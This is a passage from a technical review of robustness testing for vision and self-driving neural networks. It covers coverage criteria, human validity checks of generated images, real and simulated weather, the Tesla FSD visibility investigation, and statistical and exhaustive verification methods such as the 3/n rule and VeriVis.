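Another control is to leave the pictures unaltered and compare different subsets of them. In *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021), Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues computed rank correlations between coverage criteria and the number of faults that subsets of test inputs found. Distance-based surprise coverage did not correlate significantly with faults for any dataset or network, and they concluded that coverage in general was not a good indicator of fault detection.

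Few of these experiments used the image changes that DeepTest had made popular. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) observe in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* that work on coverage has mostly treated adversarial examples as the faults to be found. Toohey, Raunak and Binkley (2021) instead applied realistic transformations to pictures for a driving network and studied how these affected neuron coverage and the network's output. This design is better suited to studying realistic image changes, but the confound applies here too. If fog changes both the coverage and the steering angle, coverage may still be useless for telling which foggy pictures cause errors.

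### Better criteria, diversity and test selection

Making a coverage criterion harder to satisfy does not make its targets relevant to errors, though supporters of coverage can reply that these studies count only against crude criteria. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (Sekhon and Fleming, 2019) uses a harder criterion that counts combinations of neurons in neighbouring layers, and 550 guided test inputs reached only 31% coverage. A search therefore takes longer to run out of targets under this criterion.

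*Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) offers more direct support. It reports that the failure rate had a significant positive correlation with the coverage of "critical pathways", chains of neurons through the layers, in every network tested. However, the method selects neurons linked to failures, so tests that activate them should fail more often. The correlation is useful for debugging a known fault, but it is weak evidence that broad coverage reveals unknown ones.

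A recent review by Kim and colleagues of NLC, a refined coverage criterion, shows that NLC can fall when tests are added. If two pictures give a neuron outputs of 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding pictures with outputs of 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5. Yuan and colleagues had dealt with this by updating the figure only when it increases, but then the result depends on the order of the pictures. Kim and colleagues shuffled the same test sets 20 times and found differences of up to 10.42% between the highest and lowest values. Although NLC is meant to describe all layers, the last layer contributed more than 89% of the total in every case.

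Kim and colleagues also questioned Yuan and colleagues' evidence that NLC works. Yuan and colleagues assumed that certain test sets were better than others and checked whether NLC ranked them accordingly. One assumption was that ordinary test pictures reveal faults better than pictures with small adversarial changes that leave the network's answers unchanged. Kim and colleagues tried both kinds on 101 CIFAR-10 networks with deliberately introduced faults. The ordinary pictures exposed 44 of the faulty networks and the altered ones 46. This result doesn't support the assumed ranking, though a difference of two doesn't show that the altered pictures are better.

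Kim and colleagues recommend that future studies use seeded faults and a series of test sets, each containing the previous one. Much current work still doesn't measure errors. *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (2025), for example, examines how six coverage measures vary with the depth and settings of ten networks. Its results help in interpreting a coverage figure, but not in deciding whether that figure indicates good testing.

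A second reply is that coverage is a proxy for the real aim, diversity. But a tester can measure the diversity of the pictures directly, without looking inside the network, as Aghababaeyan and colleagues propose. Coverage also can't reveal what the network never learned, as Foretellix pointed out in its criticism of DeepXplore. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) adds that a test set with high coverage may share the biases of the training set.

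Coverage also hasn't done well at choosing which pictures to label or run first. *DeepGini* (2019) points out that almost every picture, measured on its own, has the same k-multisection coverage. A picture gives each neuron one output, which falls into one of that neuron's k sections, so with k = 1,000 nearly every picture ties at 0.1%. *Neuron Sensitivity Guided Test Case Selection for Deep Learning Testing* (2023) found coverage-based ranking neither effective nor efficient.

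Surprise is more promising for this purpose because it gives each picture its own score and can flag input unlike the training data. However, *Exploring ML testing in practice* (2022), a review carried out with the camera maker Axis Communications, reports that a team there compared surprise with other measures and chose a different one, partly because the surprise calculation did not scale to its dataset.

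### Where coverage remains useful

The evidence supports using coverage to help diagnose gaps in a test set. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) presents DNNCov, a tool that displays which neurons a test set activated and how many tests activated each. A developer who finds that a large part of a layer stayed inactive can look for pictures that activate it and check whether they show something the test set lacks. Kim and colleagues recommend reporting coverage layer by layer, so that one layer's coverage does not obscure that of the others.

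A fuzzer may also use coverage as a secondary rule for selecting inputs, if the tester limits the strength of the image changes and finds that the rule beats random selection on the same budget. The studies do not justify stopping tests at a particular coverage figure, or calling one network safer than another because its tests covered more neurons.

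## Checks against human judgement, real weather and driving in a loop

The error counts from these tools rest on the assumptions that an altered picture still shows what its seed image showed, and that a wrong answer on one picture would matter to a moving car. Researchers have tested both by showing the pictures to people, photographing real bad weather and letting networks steer.

### Can people still read the generated pictures?

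Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, call an input valid if a person can confidently give it one of the labels the network is meant to choose from. A valid image can be unrealistic, such as a heavily edited photograph of a dog that looks absurd but still obviously shows a dog. Its correct label can also differ from the original image's, as when a 5 is changed into a readable 6.

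One study ran five test generators against classifiers for handwritten digits, photographed house numbers and ImageNet. The generators included DLFuzz and a version of DeepXplore changed to look for mistakes by a single network. Sinvad and Feature Perturbations make pictures with generative models, and DeepJanus converts a digit to an outline and bends it. Each tool produced 100 pictures per digit dataset and 20 for ImageNet that the classifier supposedly got wrong, starting from the digit 5 for the digit datasets and from pizza for ImageNet. Each picture was shown to two of the 220 people recruited online, who either chose one of the classes or answered that it showed none of them.

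In each cell below, the first figure is the share of pictures that people accepted as valid, and the second is the share of those that still had the original label.

| Generator | Handwritten digits | House numbers | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 81%, 92% | 77%, 79% | 90%, 94% |
| DLFuzz | 100%, 99% | 96%, 50% | 100%, 95% |
| Sinvad | 100%, 58% | 90%, 9% | 60%, 83% |
| Feature Perturbations | 99%, 54% | 81%, 46% | 100%, 100% |
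| DeepJanus | 100%, 93% | 61%, 9% | not run |

A reported failure is genuine only if the picture passes both checks. Multiplying the two figures gives about 75% genuine failures for DeepXplore on handwritten digits, 61% on house numbers and 85% on ImageNet, but 8% for Sinvad on house numbers. Most of Sinvad's pictures look like real house numbers but show a different digit, so a network that reads the new digit correctly is recorded as wrong.

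These false-alarm rates are much higher than the 2% that Tian and colleagues found when they checked DeepTest's output themselves, though the tasks are too different for a direct comparison. DLFuzz's results agree with its developers' check, except on house numbers, where half the valid pictures lost their label. Some of that loss may be due to the dataset, because house numbers are hard to read at 32 by 32 pixels and the pictures often include part of a neighbouring digit.

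The validity figures are also somewhat generous, because Riccio and Tonella dropped every picture on which the two raters disagreed about validity, which was about a quarter to a third of the house numbers. People can hardly label a picture with confidence if one of two raters can't identify what it shows. If those pictures count as invalid, DeepXplore's score on house numbers falls from 77% to 52%.

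### Automatic filters

Paying two people to check every test image is expensive, so Riccio and Tonella also tried two automatic validators, DAIV and SelfOracle. Both use a network trained to compress a picture and rebuild it. The network rebuilds unfamiliar pictures less accurately than ones that resemble its training data, so a poor reconstruction suggests an invalid input. DAIV sets its threshold using a second dataset of deliberately unsuitable pictures, while SelfOracle needs only the training data and a chosen rate of false alarms.

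The validators matched human judgement 78% of the time on average, which Riccio and Tonella call a good match. However, people accepted most of the pictures, so a filter that accepted everything would have scored about 88% on the same average.

The detailed counts look worse. Both raters rejected 95 pictures. Thirty of these were house numbers from DeepJanus, a set in which the validators rejected almost every picture, including 46 that people could read. Of the other 65, DAIV rejected ten and SelfOracle none. On DeepXplore's handwritten digits, both validators accepted all 18 pictures that people had rejected, and rejected at least 60 of the 75 that people had accepted. DeepXplore often leaves the background slightly grey, which doesn't bother people but never occurs in the training data. The validators measure how familiar a picture is, which turned out to be a poor guide to whether people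 can read it.

### Turning human tolerance into a parameter range

DeepTest rotates pictures by up to 30 degrees and brightens them by up to 100 grey levels, but nothing in the method justifies these limits. In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) proposed setting limits on the principle that a vision system should cope with any change that does not affect people's performance.

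They could not simply ask how much extra brightness people tolerate, because brightening a dark picture helps and brightening a bright one hurts. Instead they measured the visible damage to each picture:

Δ(x, x′) = 1 − VIF(x, x′),

where x is the original, x′ the altered picture, and VIF (visual information fidelity) an existing measure of image quality that equals 1 when nothing has been lost. Δ is set to 0 if the change is invisible or improves the picture.

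About 2,000 people took part in Hu and colleagues' experiment. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a burst of visual noise, and the participant had to decide whether it had shown a car. The experiment used eight transformations, with 1,000 pairs of original and altered pictures for each and five answers per picture. Hu and colleagues sorted the pairs by Δ and used a statistical test to find the level at which people did significantly worse than on the originals.

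This gives two thresholds for each transformation. Up to the first, people are as accurate on the altered images as on the originals. Up to the second, their answers, right or wrong, match those they gave for the originals as often as they do for barely altered images.

| Transformation | ImageNet: accuracy, same answer | CIFAR-10: accuracy, same answer |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.87, 0.87 | 0.78, 0.89 |
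| Contrast | 0.77, 0.28 | 0.63, 0.86 |
| Frost | 0.84, 0.91 | 0.61, 0.61 |
| JPEG compression | 0.94, 0.94 | 0.60, 0.60 |
| Defocus blur | 0.98, 0.94 | not tested |

(The paper's text gives slightly lower values for brightness on ImageNet, 0.80 and 0.86.)

People can evidently recognize a car in a badly damaged picture. The two values for contrast on ImageNet can both be correct, because average accuracy stays about the same when about as many answers change from wrong to right as from right to wrong.

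A tester can turn a threshold into a parameter range by increasing the brightness setting β on one seed image step by step and computing Δ at each step. The range ends where Δ passes 0.87. The limit might be an increase of 120 grey levels for a dim street but only 40 for a snowy one, so each seed image gets its own range. A verifier could then try to prove local robustness over each range, and a failure inside it would be harder to dismiss as an unfair test.

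This justification has limits. The thresholds differ between ImageNet and CIFAR-10, so a new kind of picture needs a new experiment. VIF suits blur, noise and changes in light or colour, but it isn't designed for rotation or shifts, so DeepTest's geometric ranges are still arbitrary. Recognizing a car is also a different task from steering. A driver may recognize the car ahead through heavy frost on the windscreen and still misjudge its distance, though drivers have longer than a fifth of a second to look.

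Hu and colleagues compared the ranges of image change that they found people tolerate with the changes in ImageNet-C. The benchmark's brightness changes exceed what people tolerate, so some of the errors models make on those images may be excusable. Its Gaussian noise, defocus blur and frost don't reach the limit of what people tolerate, so its blur scores don't cover some blurrier images that people can still recognise.

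They then tested 13 image classifiers on the car task, and none met the requirements with 95% confidence, though many of the gaps were tiny. ResNet50 was 99.53% accurate on original pictures and 99.08% accurate under tolerable Gaussian noise, a drop of 0.45 points. A network passed only if the drop plus 1.645 times the drop's standard deviation was zero or less. With ResNet50's standard deviation of 0.61 points, even a perfect score on the noisy pictures would have failed. The larger gaps are more informative. One CIFAR-10 network fell from 99.4% to 91.3% under changes in contrast that did not reduce people's accuracy.

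The requirement applies to average accuracy over the range, so a network could meet it and still fail on many pictures at particular settings. It gives a sensible range for testing or proving local robustness, but does not replace the test or proof.

### Photographed weather

People can judge whether they can read a picture with added fog, but not whether a camera in real fog would have produced it, so checking that requires real photographs. The best-known collection for driving is *ACDC*, by Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021), with 4,006 pictures divided equally among fog, night, rain and snow. Each comes with a picture of the same scene in normal conditions, which serves as the seed image.

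The pairs match less closely than artificial ones because the two photographs were taken at different times, so the traffic has changed and the camera is not in exactly the same place. A difference in a network's output can come from these changes as well as from the weather. The labels mark what each pixel shows, such as road or pedestrian, but give no steering angle, so the collection can't be used to repeat DeepTest's experiment. Each picture also has a mask showing the regions whose content is uncertain, which lets researchers separate a network's mistakes from places where the weather has obscured the scene.

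Showing that errors on artificial weather predict errors on real weather takes more evidence than showing that both kinds of weather cause errors. Suppose a network fails on 10% of artificial fog pictures and 10% of real ones. The failures may still involve distant cars in one set and lane markings in the other, in which case retraining on the artificial pictures might not fix any of the errors that occur on the road. To test whether one predicts the other, researchers would have to run several networks on both kinds of picture and check whether the same networks make the most errors on both, and on the same kinds of scene.

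The detector that Michaelis and colleagues trained with painted textures improved far more in artificial fog than on real night-time photographs. This is a reason not to assume that a gain on generated weather will carry over to the road, though it doesn't show that results from artificial fog are misleading, because fog and night are different conditions. In *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, Haq, Shin and colleagues (2020) found more encouraging evidence for simulators: steering networks made errors of similar size on simulated and real driving pictures. Similar average errors would justify using a simulator to estimate how large a network's errors are, but not to predict which real pictures it will get wrong.

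### When each steering command changes the next picture

DeepXplore and DeepTest give a network pictures from a fixed set, and the network's output has no effect on the pictures that follow. In a car, the steering command moves the car and so changes what the camera sees next, which engineers call a closed loop.

Some arithmetic shows how much this matters. Take a car with axles 2.8 metres apart, travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) with a camera that records 20 frames per second. If the steering is wrong by an angle δ while the car covers a distance d on a straight road, the car moves sideways by roughly

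y ≈ d² · tan δ / (2 · 2.8).

A 10-degree steering error on a single frame lasts a twentieth of a second, or 0.75 metres of travel. The car moves less than 2 centimetres sideways and ends up pointing 2.7 degrees off course. A real steering system could hardly turn the wheels that far in that time. If the network's output is correct on the next frames, the car steers back and the passengers may not notice. DeepTest would still count this as an error under the stricter reading of its tolerance, about 3.4 degrees.

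A 3-degree error on every frame would pass the same test. After one second the car would have drifted 2.1 metres sideways. A car 1.8 metres wide in a lane 3.5 metres wide has 0.85 metres to spare on each side, so it would reach the edge of the lane in about two thirds of a second.

This second calculation assumes that the network doesn't react to its own drift. A working network does, because the camera records the road from an off-centre position when the car drifts. Suppose the network has a constant bias of 3 degrees but also steers back by 5 degrees for every metre the car is from the centre of its lane. If the steering is stable, the car settles where the two cancel, 0.6 metres off centre and still in its lane. If the network steers back by only 2 degrees per metre, the car settles 1.5 metres off centre, partly in the next lane. Both networks make the same 3-degree error on a picture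 taken from the centre of the lane, so a test on that picture can't distinguish them.

Drift can also lead to more drift, because training pictures mostly come from people driving near the centre of their lane. The network has had less training on the views from a car that has drifted, so its errors may grow.

Haq and colleagues tested steering networks both on fixed pictures and in a closed loop, using a simulator for the loop. Many of the safety violations in the closed loop did not show up in the tests on fixed pictures, while large errors on fixed pictures always went with severe violations in the loop. This suggests that tests on fixed pictures are more likely to miss dangerous behaviour than to exaggerate it. Some isolated errors may still be harmless, but the results weaken the case that a car will usually correct the errors such tests find.

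Closed-loop tests mostly take place in simulators because, as Deng and colleagues note, road tests are expensive and can hardly cover all kinds of weather and road. They add that several studies have questioned whether simulated scenes are faithful enough. *Mind the Gap!* (Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella, 2022) compared a small physical car with a simulated copy. Important differences in behaviour remained even with a faithful copy, though for some test set-ups the simulated result did carry over and the physical test was unnecessary. These results come from a model car on an indoor track, so the gap could be quite different for a full-sized car on a motorway in fog.

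### Crashes in glare, fog and dust

Evidence from real roads doesn't depend on whether test images are realistic. In October 2024 NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, opened an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) after four reported crashes in reduced visibility. FSD is a driver-assistance system that relies on cameras alone. It steers, brakes and accelerates while the driver is supposed to supervise.

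The regulator closed this preliminary stage on March 18, 2026 and upgraded the case to an engineering analysis (NHTSA, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2026). By then it had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the regulator reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, or did not warn the driver until immediately before impact. In some, it also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla began work on an update to its detection of poor visibility in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash. Tesla concluded that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes.

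The alleged defect is one that neither DeepXplore nor DeepTest looks for. The regulator is asking whether the system notices that its view has become poor and warns the driver in time. A network could perform badly in fog and still be part of an acceptable system if the car reliably recognized the fog and handed over control early. SelfOracle was originally designed for a similar task, detecting unfamiliar input in self-driving cars. It performed poorly on digits. That doesn't tell us how it would do on the road, but it is a reason not to assume that this kind of detection is easy.

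The investigation also covers a narrower set of conditions than DeepTest's simulated weather. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter sent to Tesla on July 2, defines reduced visibility as conditions the vehicle cannot clear, such as glare, fog and airborne dust. It notes that wipers and headlights can deal with general rain and darkness. In October 2026, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* reported that the analysis was continuing and covered about 3.2 million vehicles. The regulator has not concluded that the software is defective.

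The nine crashes can't show that any particular network is unsafe in fog. Each crash involved cameras, several pieces of software, a warning system and a driver, and the published findings don't separate their contributions. The cars also ran different versions of the software. There is also no crash rate, because nobody outside Tesla knows how many miles FSD has driven in fog or glare without incident. The regulator believes gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting, so the true number may be higher than nine. And since the investigation covers only crashes in poor visibility, it can't show how much more often the system crashes in fog than in clear air.

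Tesla's answers to the July letter could fill some of these gaps. The questions cover monthly mileage in each driving mode, the greatest distance at which the system detects and classifies objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare, and the delay between recognizing poor visibility and alerting the driver. The mileage would still not be broken down by weather, but the detection distances would allow a direct comparison of one deployed system in clear and degraded conditions.

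## What a finite set of tests can establish

A test run without failures covers some settings of some transformations on some seed images. Its implications for untested cases depend on how the tester chose the tested ones. Random choice supports a statistical bound on how often the network fails. A regular grid can support a proof, but only if the network's output changes slowly from one setting to the next. For a few transformations, a program can test every distinct image they can produce.

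### Random settings and the 3/n rule

Take one seed image and draw n rotation angles at random, independently and uniformly, from 0 to 30 degrees. Let p be the failure rate, meaning the share of the range in which the network's output is wrong. One draw avoids the failures with probability 1 − p, so all n draws avoid them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If no draw fails, the tester can rule out, with 95% confidence, every p for which this probability is below 0.05. That leaves

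p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

where the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. With 300 draws the limit is 1%, and with 3,000 it is 0.1%.

The rule is familiar in medicine. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it for more than 30 patients, to remind surgeons that a series of operations without complications does not mean the risk is zero. For a driving network, a limit of 1% still allows many failures. At 20 frames per second, a network that is wrong on 1% of frames makes an error every five seconds on average.

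The rule also can't exclude narrow failures. Suppose the network fails only in a band 0.01 degrees wide. A random angle lands in that band with probability 0.01/30, or 1 in 3,000. The probability that 300 draws all miss it is (1 − 1/3,000)³⁰⁰, or about 90%. The tester would need about 9,000 draws for a 95% chance of hitting it, and could still miss a band of 0.001 degrees.

The failure rate also depends on the distribution from which the tests are drawn. If a network fails only between 1.0 and 1.2 degrees of tilt, its failure rate is 0.7% when angles are drawn uniformly from 0 to 30 degrees, but 10% for a camera whose mount can tilt by at most 2 degrees, with every angle equally likely. Testers rarely know how often each degree of tilt or blur occurs on the road. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) proposes a conservative estimate of the risk when the distribution is unknown.

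### From one picture to many

The 3/n rule also applies to seed images if the tester draws them independently from the images the network will process. Video frames rarely meet this condition. Three hundred consecutive frames at 20 per second show 15 seconds of one road, so they are closer to one independent draw than to 300.

Trying many settings on each picture doesn't make up for having few pictures. Suppose a tester draws 300 seed images, tries 300 random angles on each, and sees no failure in the 90,000 tests. Applying the rule to all 90,000 would give a failure rate of at most 0.0033%. But if one picture in 100 fails at every angle, the true average failure rate is 1%, or 300 times the supposed limit, and a sample of 300 pictures will still contain no such picture about 5% of the time. The tester can conclude only, with 95% confidence, that at most about 1.05% of pictures have a failure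 rate above 1%.

Pei, Wang and colleagues review DeepXplore, DeepTest and three verifiers in *Bringing Engineering Rigor to Deep Learning*. They acknowledge that all these tools check individual pictures, and write that the guarantees "should hopefully also generalize" to other pictures from the same source. If the seed images are sampled at random, testers can estimate how often the guarantees hold for those other pictures. *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) also treats robustness across inputs as a question of probability.

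No such calculation is possible for the choice of transformations, because nobody can sample at random from a complete list of what can happen to a camera image. A network that passes 300 rotations may still fail in fog. *Assurance in Software Testing* (Böhme, 2018) makes the same point about ordinary programs, where a statistical guarantee covers only errors that the testing tool can both generate and recognize.

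### Why guided searches don't support the bound

Böhme describes a meeting with a company whose fuzzer helps certify medical devices. The certification scheme did not specify how much fuzzing was enough, so the individual security researcher decided when to stop, mostly from experience. Böhme wanted to replace this judgement with statistics, but the simplest statistics require independent draws from one fixed distribution. A tool can meet this requirement if it ignores the results of earlier tests, but not if it runs a guided search, which uses each result to choose what to try next.

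The bound can be misleading when applied to a gradient search, as an experiment by Engstrom and colleagues with rotated and shifted pictures shows. On CIFAR-10, a search of 200 gradient steps found no failure on 62.7% of the pictures. A tester who counted these steps as 200 independent draws would conclude that each of those pictures had a failure rate of at most 1.5%. At that rate, ten random draws would find a failure on at most 14% of them. In fact, ten random draws left only 20.1% of all pictures without a failure, so they must have found failures on at least two thirds of the pictures where the gradient search had found none.

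Coverage-guided searches are also biased toward variants of images that have already succeeded. DeepTest puts successful images back on its stack, so hundreds of test images may descend from a few seed images and share their peculiarities. Böhme's earlier paper, *STADS* (2018), found that this kind of bias strongly affects estimates early in a fuzzing run and shrinks as the fuzzer makes fewer discoveries. He suggests that testers could adapt corrections from ecology, where researchers also search harder where they have already found something.

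Böhme borrows another tool from ecology, the Good-Turing estimate. The tester sorts tests by some visible behaviour and estimates the chance that the next test shows a new behaviour as f₁/n, where f₁ is the number of behaviours seen exactly once in n tests. Suppose a classifier is right on 1,000 random foggy pictures, and the tester sorts them by the class with the second-highest score. If 12 classes came second exactly once, the estimated chance that the next picture has a new runner-up is 1.2%. If the tester also counts an error as a new behaviour, the chance of an error should be no higher. Here the 3/n rule gives a tighter limit of 0.3% with a stated confidence, but the Good-Turing estimate is more useful for judging how much unfamiliar behaviour remains.

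### Grids

John Rushby, whom Böhme quotes, explained that engineers can test a bridge at a few points and draw conclusions about the rest because it responds continuously to its load. A program, by contrast, can behave quite differently on two nearly equal inputs. A neural network is more like the bridge in this respect. The scores of a ReLU network change continuously with the pixel values, so a sufficiently small change in the picture changes them only slightly.

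To prove that a network also behaves correctly between the tested angles, the tester needs a number L, called a Lipschitz constant, such that the output changes by at most L for each degree of rotation. On a grid with steps of 3 degrees, like DeepTest's, every angle is within 1.5 degrees of a test, so the output there differs from the tested one by at most 1.5·L. If the steering angle may deviate by up to 3.4 degrees and L is 0.2, a deviation of at most 3.4 − 0.3 = 3.1 degrees at every grid point is enough. For a classifier, the margin at every grid point has to exceed 1.5·L, where L now limits the change in the margin per degree.

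L is hard to find. Measured differences between neighbouring grid points give only a lower limit. Multiplying together the largest factors by which each layer can magnify a change gives a simple upper limit, but it may be far too high. If each of ten layers can at most double a change, the product is 1,024, though the real network may never come close to that. With a margin of 0.5 and an L of 1,000 per degree, the grid points would have to be less than 0.001 degrees apart, which means over 30,000 images for a 30-degree range.

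A tester who doesn't know L can't rely on failures forming wide, regular bands, because failures under brightness changes often don't. Pei and colleagues plotted the settings at which one classifier failed. Failures under blur began above a certain filter size, but the failing brightness levels followed no obvious pattern.

Korman, Reichman and Tsur (2011), in *Tight Approximation of Image Matching*, show that a limited grid of transformations is enough for the related problem of finding the one that best aligns two images. In a smooth picture, where neighbouring pixels mostly have similar values, two nearly equal transformations give nearly equal average pixel differences. But a network can react strongly to a small average change in the picture, so a proof about its output also needs a limit on how strongly it reacts.

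Grids also grow quickly with the number of parameters. Ten settings for each of six parameters make a million images per seed image. At 6 milliseconds per image, that takes 100 minutes for one seed and about 69 days for a thousand. Random sampling avoids this growth, since 300 draws without a failure give a limit of 1% on the failure rate for any number of parameters. But it can miss failure regions that are large in every direction. A region that covers a tenth of the range of each of six parameters fills only a millionth of the whole space, and 300 random draws miss it 99.97% of the time.

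### VeriVis: trying every distinct picture

Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), the four researchers who built DeepXplore, found a way to cover a continuous range of image changes with finitely many tests. Their tool VeriVis, presented in *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning*, relies on pixel values and positions being whole numbers. Many slightly different settings therefore produce exactly the same picture, and one test per picture is enough.

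For brightness this is easy to see. Once the software rounds to whole grey levels, adding 20.1 has the same effect as adding 20, so only the 511 whole numbers from −255 to 255 matter. For rotation, VeriVis assumes that the software moves each pixel and rounds its new position to the nearest grid point. Consider a pixel 100 places to the right of the centre. After a rotation by q degrees its height is 100·sin q, which rounds to 0 until it reaches 0.5, at about 0.286 degrees. The pixel then jumps up one row and stays there until 0.859 degrees. VeriVis calculates these jumping angles for every pixel, using

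cos q = (i·i′ + j·j′) / (√(i² + j²)·√(i′² + j′²)),

where (i, j) is the pixel's original position and (i′, j′) the point at which it crosses from one grid cell into the next. (The formula printed in the paper has i·j + i′·j′ on top, which gives wrong angles.) After sorting all the angles, the program has a list of intervals within which no pixel jumps. It runs the network once for each distinct picture and checks the answer.

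Nouvel and Rémila, in *Incremental and Transitive Discrete Rotations*, had already proved that a finite picture has only finitely many rotated versions. They showed that a picture with a radius of m pixels has fewer than 8m³ jumping angles in a full turn. The VeriVis paper gives a looser limit proportional to the square of the number of pixels, or the fourth power of the picture's width, but its counts follow the cubic pattern. They rise from 95,496 for a picture 224 pixels wide to 225,552 for one 299 pixels wide, a factor of 2.36, and (299/224)³ is 2.38. (The paper's introduction wrongly gives the smaller count for the larger picture.)

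The table shows the ranges that VeriVis tested, the number of settings for a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, and the average time per picture for the classifier VGG-19. Erosion replaces each pixel with the darkest value in its neighbourhood, and dilation replaces it with the brightest.

| Transformation | Range | Settings | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average smoothing | 2 to 10 pixels | 9 | 1.4 s |
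| Median smoothing | 2 to 10 pixels, odd sizes only | 4 | 1.1 s |
| Erosion | 2 to 5 pixels | 4 | 1.1 s |
| Dilation | 2 to 5 pixels | 4 | 1.1 s |
| Contrast | 0.5 to 2 | 32,512 | 225 s |
| Brightness | −100 to 100 | 200 | 5 s |
| Occlusion by a fixed patch | any position | 33,856 | 238 s |
| Rotation | −2 to 2 degrees | 95,496 | 715 s |
| Shear | −0.01 to 0.01 | 250,000 | 1,864 s |
| Scaling | 0.99 to 1.01 | 244,036 | 1,799 s |
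| Translation | −10 to 10 pixels | 400 | 8.6 s |
| Reflection | three kinds | 3 | 1.1 s |

The geometric ranges are much smaller than DeepTest's, which include rotations of 30 degrees. Extending the rotations to 30 degrees either way would take 15 times as long, or about three hours per picture. Shifts from −10 to 10 pixels in both directions make 21 × 21 = 441 combinations, but the count given is 400, so the program probably left out one end of each range. That would matter because the method's guarantee depends on trying every combination.

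The guarantee assumes, among other things, that the software rounds positions to the nearest pixel. Common image libraries, including the one VeriVis uses, blend neighbouring pixels by default. Blending still produces finitely many pictures, because the program rounds the blended values, but it produces far more of them. If two neighbouring pixels have grey levels of 100 and 120, a point moving from one to the other changes value in 20 steps instead of one jump, so the total number of pictures depends on the content of the original.

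The network must also give the same answer each time it receives the same picture. If a company updates an online service, the old result no longer applies. Finally, the method covers only the pictures that a program can make from one photograph. A real camera tilted by one degree records the scene again, so its picture may not be among them.

### What the headline figures mean

Pei and colleagues applied VeriVis to 15 vision systems: six ImageNet classifiers, four driving networks, and commercial image-recognition services from Google, Clarifai, IBM, Microsoft and Amazon. Because VeriVis uses only a system's outputs, it could test the commercial services without access to their networks. It found failures in all 15. A classifier failed if its top answer changed, and a driving network failed if its output moved by more than 0.1, which is 2.5 degrees on the scale Tian and colleagues describe.

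The researchers checked 12 properties, one for each transformation in the table, but only seven of them on the commercial services, which charged a tenth of a cent per query and responded slowly. At Google's average of 0.9 seconds per query, checking the rotations of a single picture would have taken a day. Most results are averages over ten seed images. Even if a network had passed on all ten, it could still fail on up to 26% of all pictures, by the exact form of the 3/n rule.

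The abstract reports that VeriVis verified 31.7% of the test images on average. This average covers one classifier, MobileNet, and four properties with only three or four settings each. Across 100,000 pictures, the classifier's answer stayed the same on 28.5% under median smoothing, 34.6% under erosion, 31.0% under dilation and 32.8% under reflection. The average excludes brightness and rotation, and Pei and colleagues note that the share of images verified falls as the number of settings grows. The reflections include turning the picture upside down, which many users would not require a classifier to handle.

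VeriVis tries every setting, so each picture it couldn't verify has a definite counterexample, and the upper and lower bounds are equal. It compares the network's answers with the network's own answer for the seed image, so the 31.7% can include pictures that the network consistently misclassifies and isn't certified accuracy. MobileNet classified 70.7% of the unaltered pictures correctly.

VeriVis also found up to 64.8 times as many violations as a gradient search like DeepXplore's. This comparison covers only brightness, which has just 200 possible settings. It counts failing settings, so if a picture fails at 65 brightness levels and the gradient search finds one of them, the ratio is 65, although both methods have shown that the network is not locally robust on that picture. Counting the pictures on which the gradient search missed every failure would be more informative.

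The third figure is a reduction in violations of up to 60.2%, which Pei and colleagues achieved by retraining VGG-16 on failing images. They measured the effect on ten test pictures under average smoothing, brightness changes and translation. Violations fell even when the retraining images came from other photographs, which is encouraging. Still, a picture that used to fail at 40 brightness levels and now fails at 16 has 60% fewer violations but cannot be verified, because verification allows no violations.

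### Combined transformations

When transformations occur together, VeriVis tries every combination of their settings, so the numbers of settings multiply. Average smoothing, brightness and translation produce 9 × 200 × 400 = 720,000 images, which VGG-19 would take a little over an hour to process. Rotation, shear and scaling produce about 5.8 × 10¹⁵ images, even within the table's narrow ranges, and these would take about a million years.

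Many of these combinations produce the same picture, but removing the duplicates still leaves too many to test. Korman and colleagues cite a proof by Hundt and Liśkiewicz that the number of different affine transformations of an n × n image (combinations of rotation, scaling, shear and translation) grows at least as fast as n¹². Doubling the width of a large picture therefore multiplies the number by about 4,000 or more. Norm-bounded perturbations are even more numerous. Pei, Wang and colleagues point out that a 28 by 28 digit has 2⁷⁸⁴ versions if each pixel can take just two values.

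Testing each transformation separately is not enough, because a network may handle a picture that is slightly smoothed or slightly darkened but fail when it is both. Pei and colleagues report that combinations produced more violations than the product of the separate counts, but this is weaker evidence of interaction than it sounds. MobileNet failed on average at 3.7 of 9 smoothing settings and 23.2 of 200 brightness settings, which gives a product of about 86. If each setting that causes a failure alone also causes one when combined with any setting of the other transformation, about 860 of the 1,800 combinations fail without any interaction.

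Even when a test tries every setting of a transformation, the choice of transformation limits what the result establishes. Pei and colleagues imitated fog by laying a fixed fog pattern over the picture and varying only how strongly they smoothed the pattern. VeriVis tried all the smoothing settings and found hundreds of failures in three systems. Passing would have established a network's safety only against that one pattern at those settings, a very small part of the fog a car might meet.

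### Estimating small failure probabilities

When researchers can't test every case, they can try to measure the failure rate more precisely. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) argues that making networks reason as people do and making them reliable in practice are different goals, and that reliability should be treated separately, in terms of probability. This is reasonable for tilt or fog, since no opponent picks the worst setting, but a low failure rate is little reassurance if the rare failures are catastrophic.

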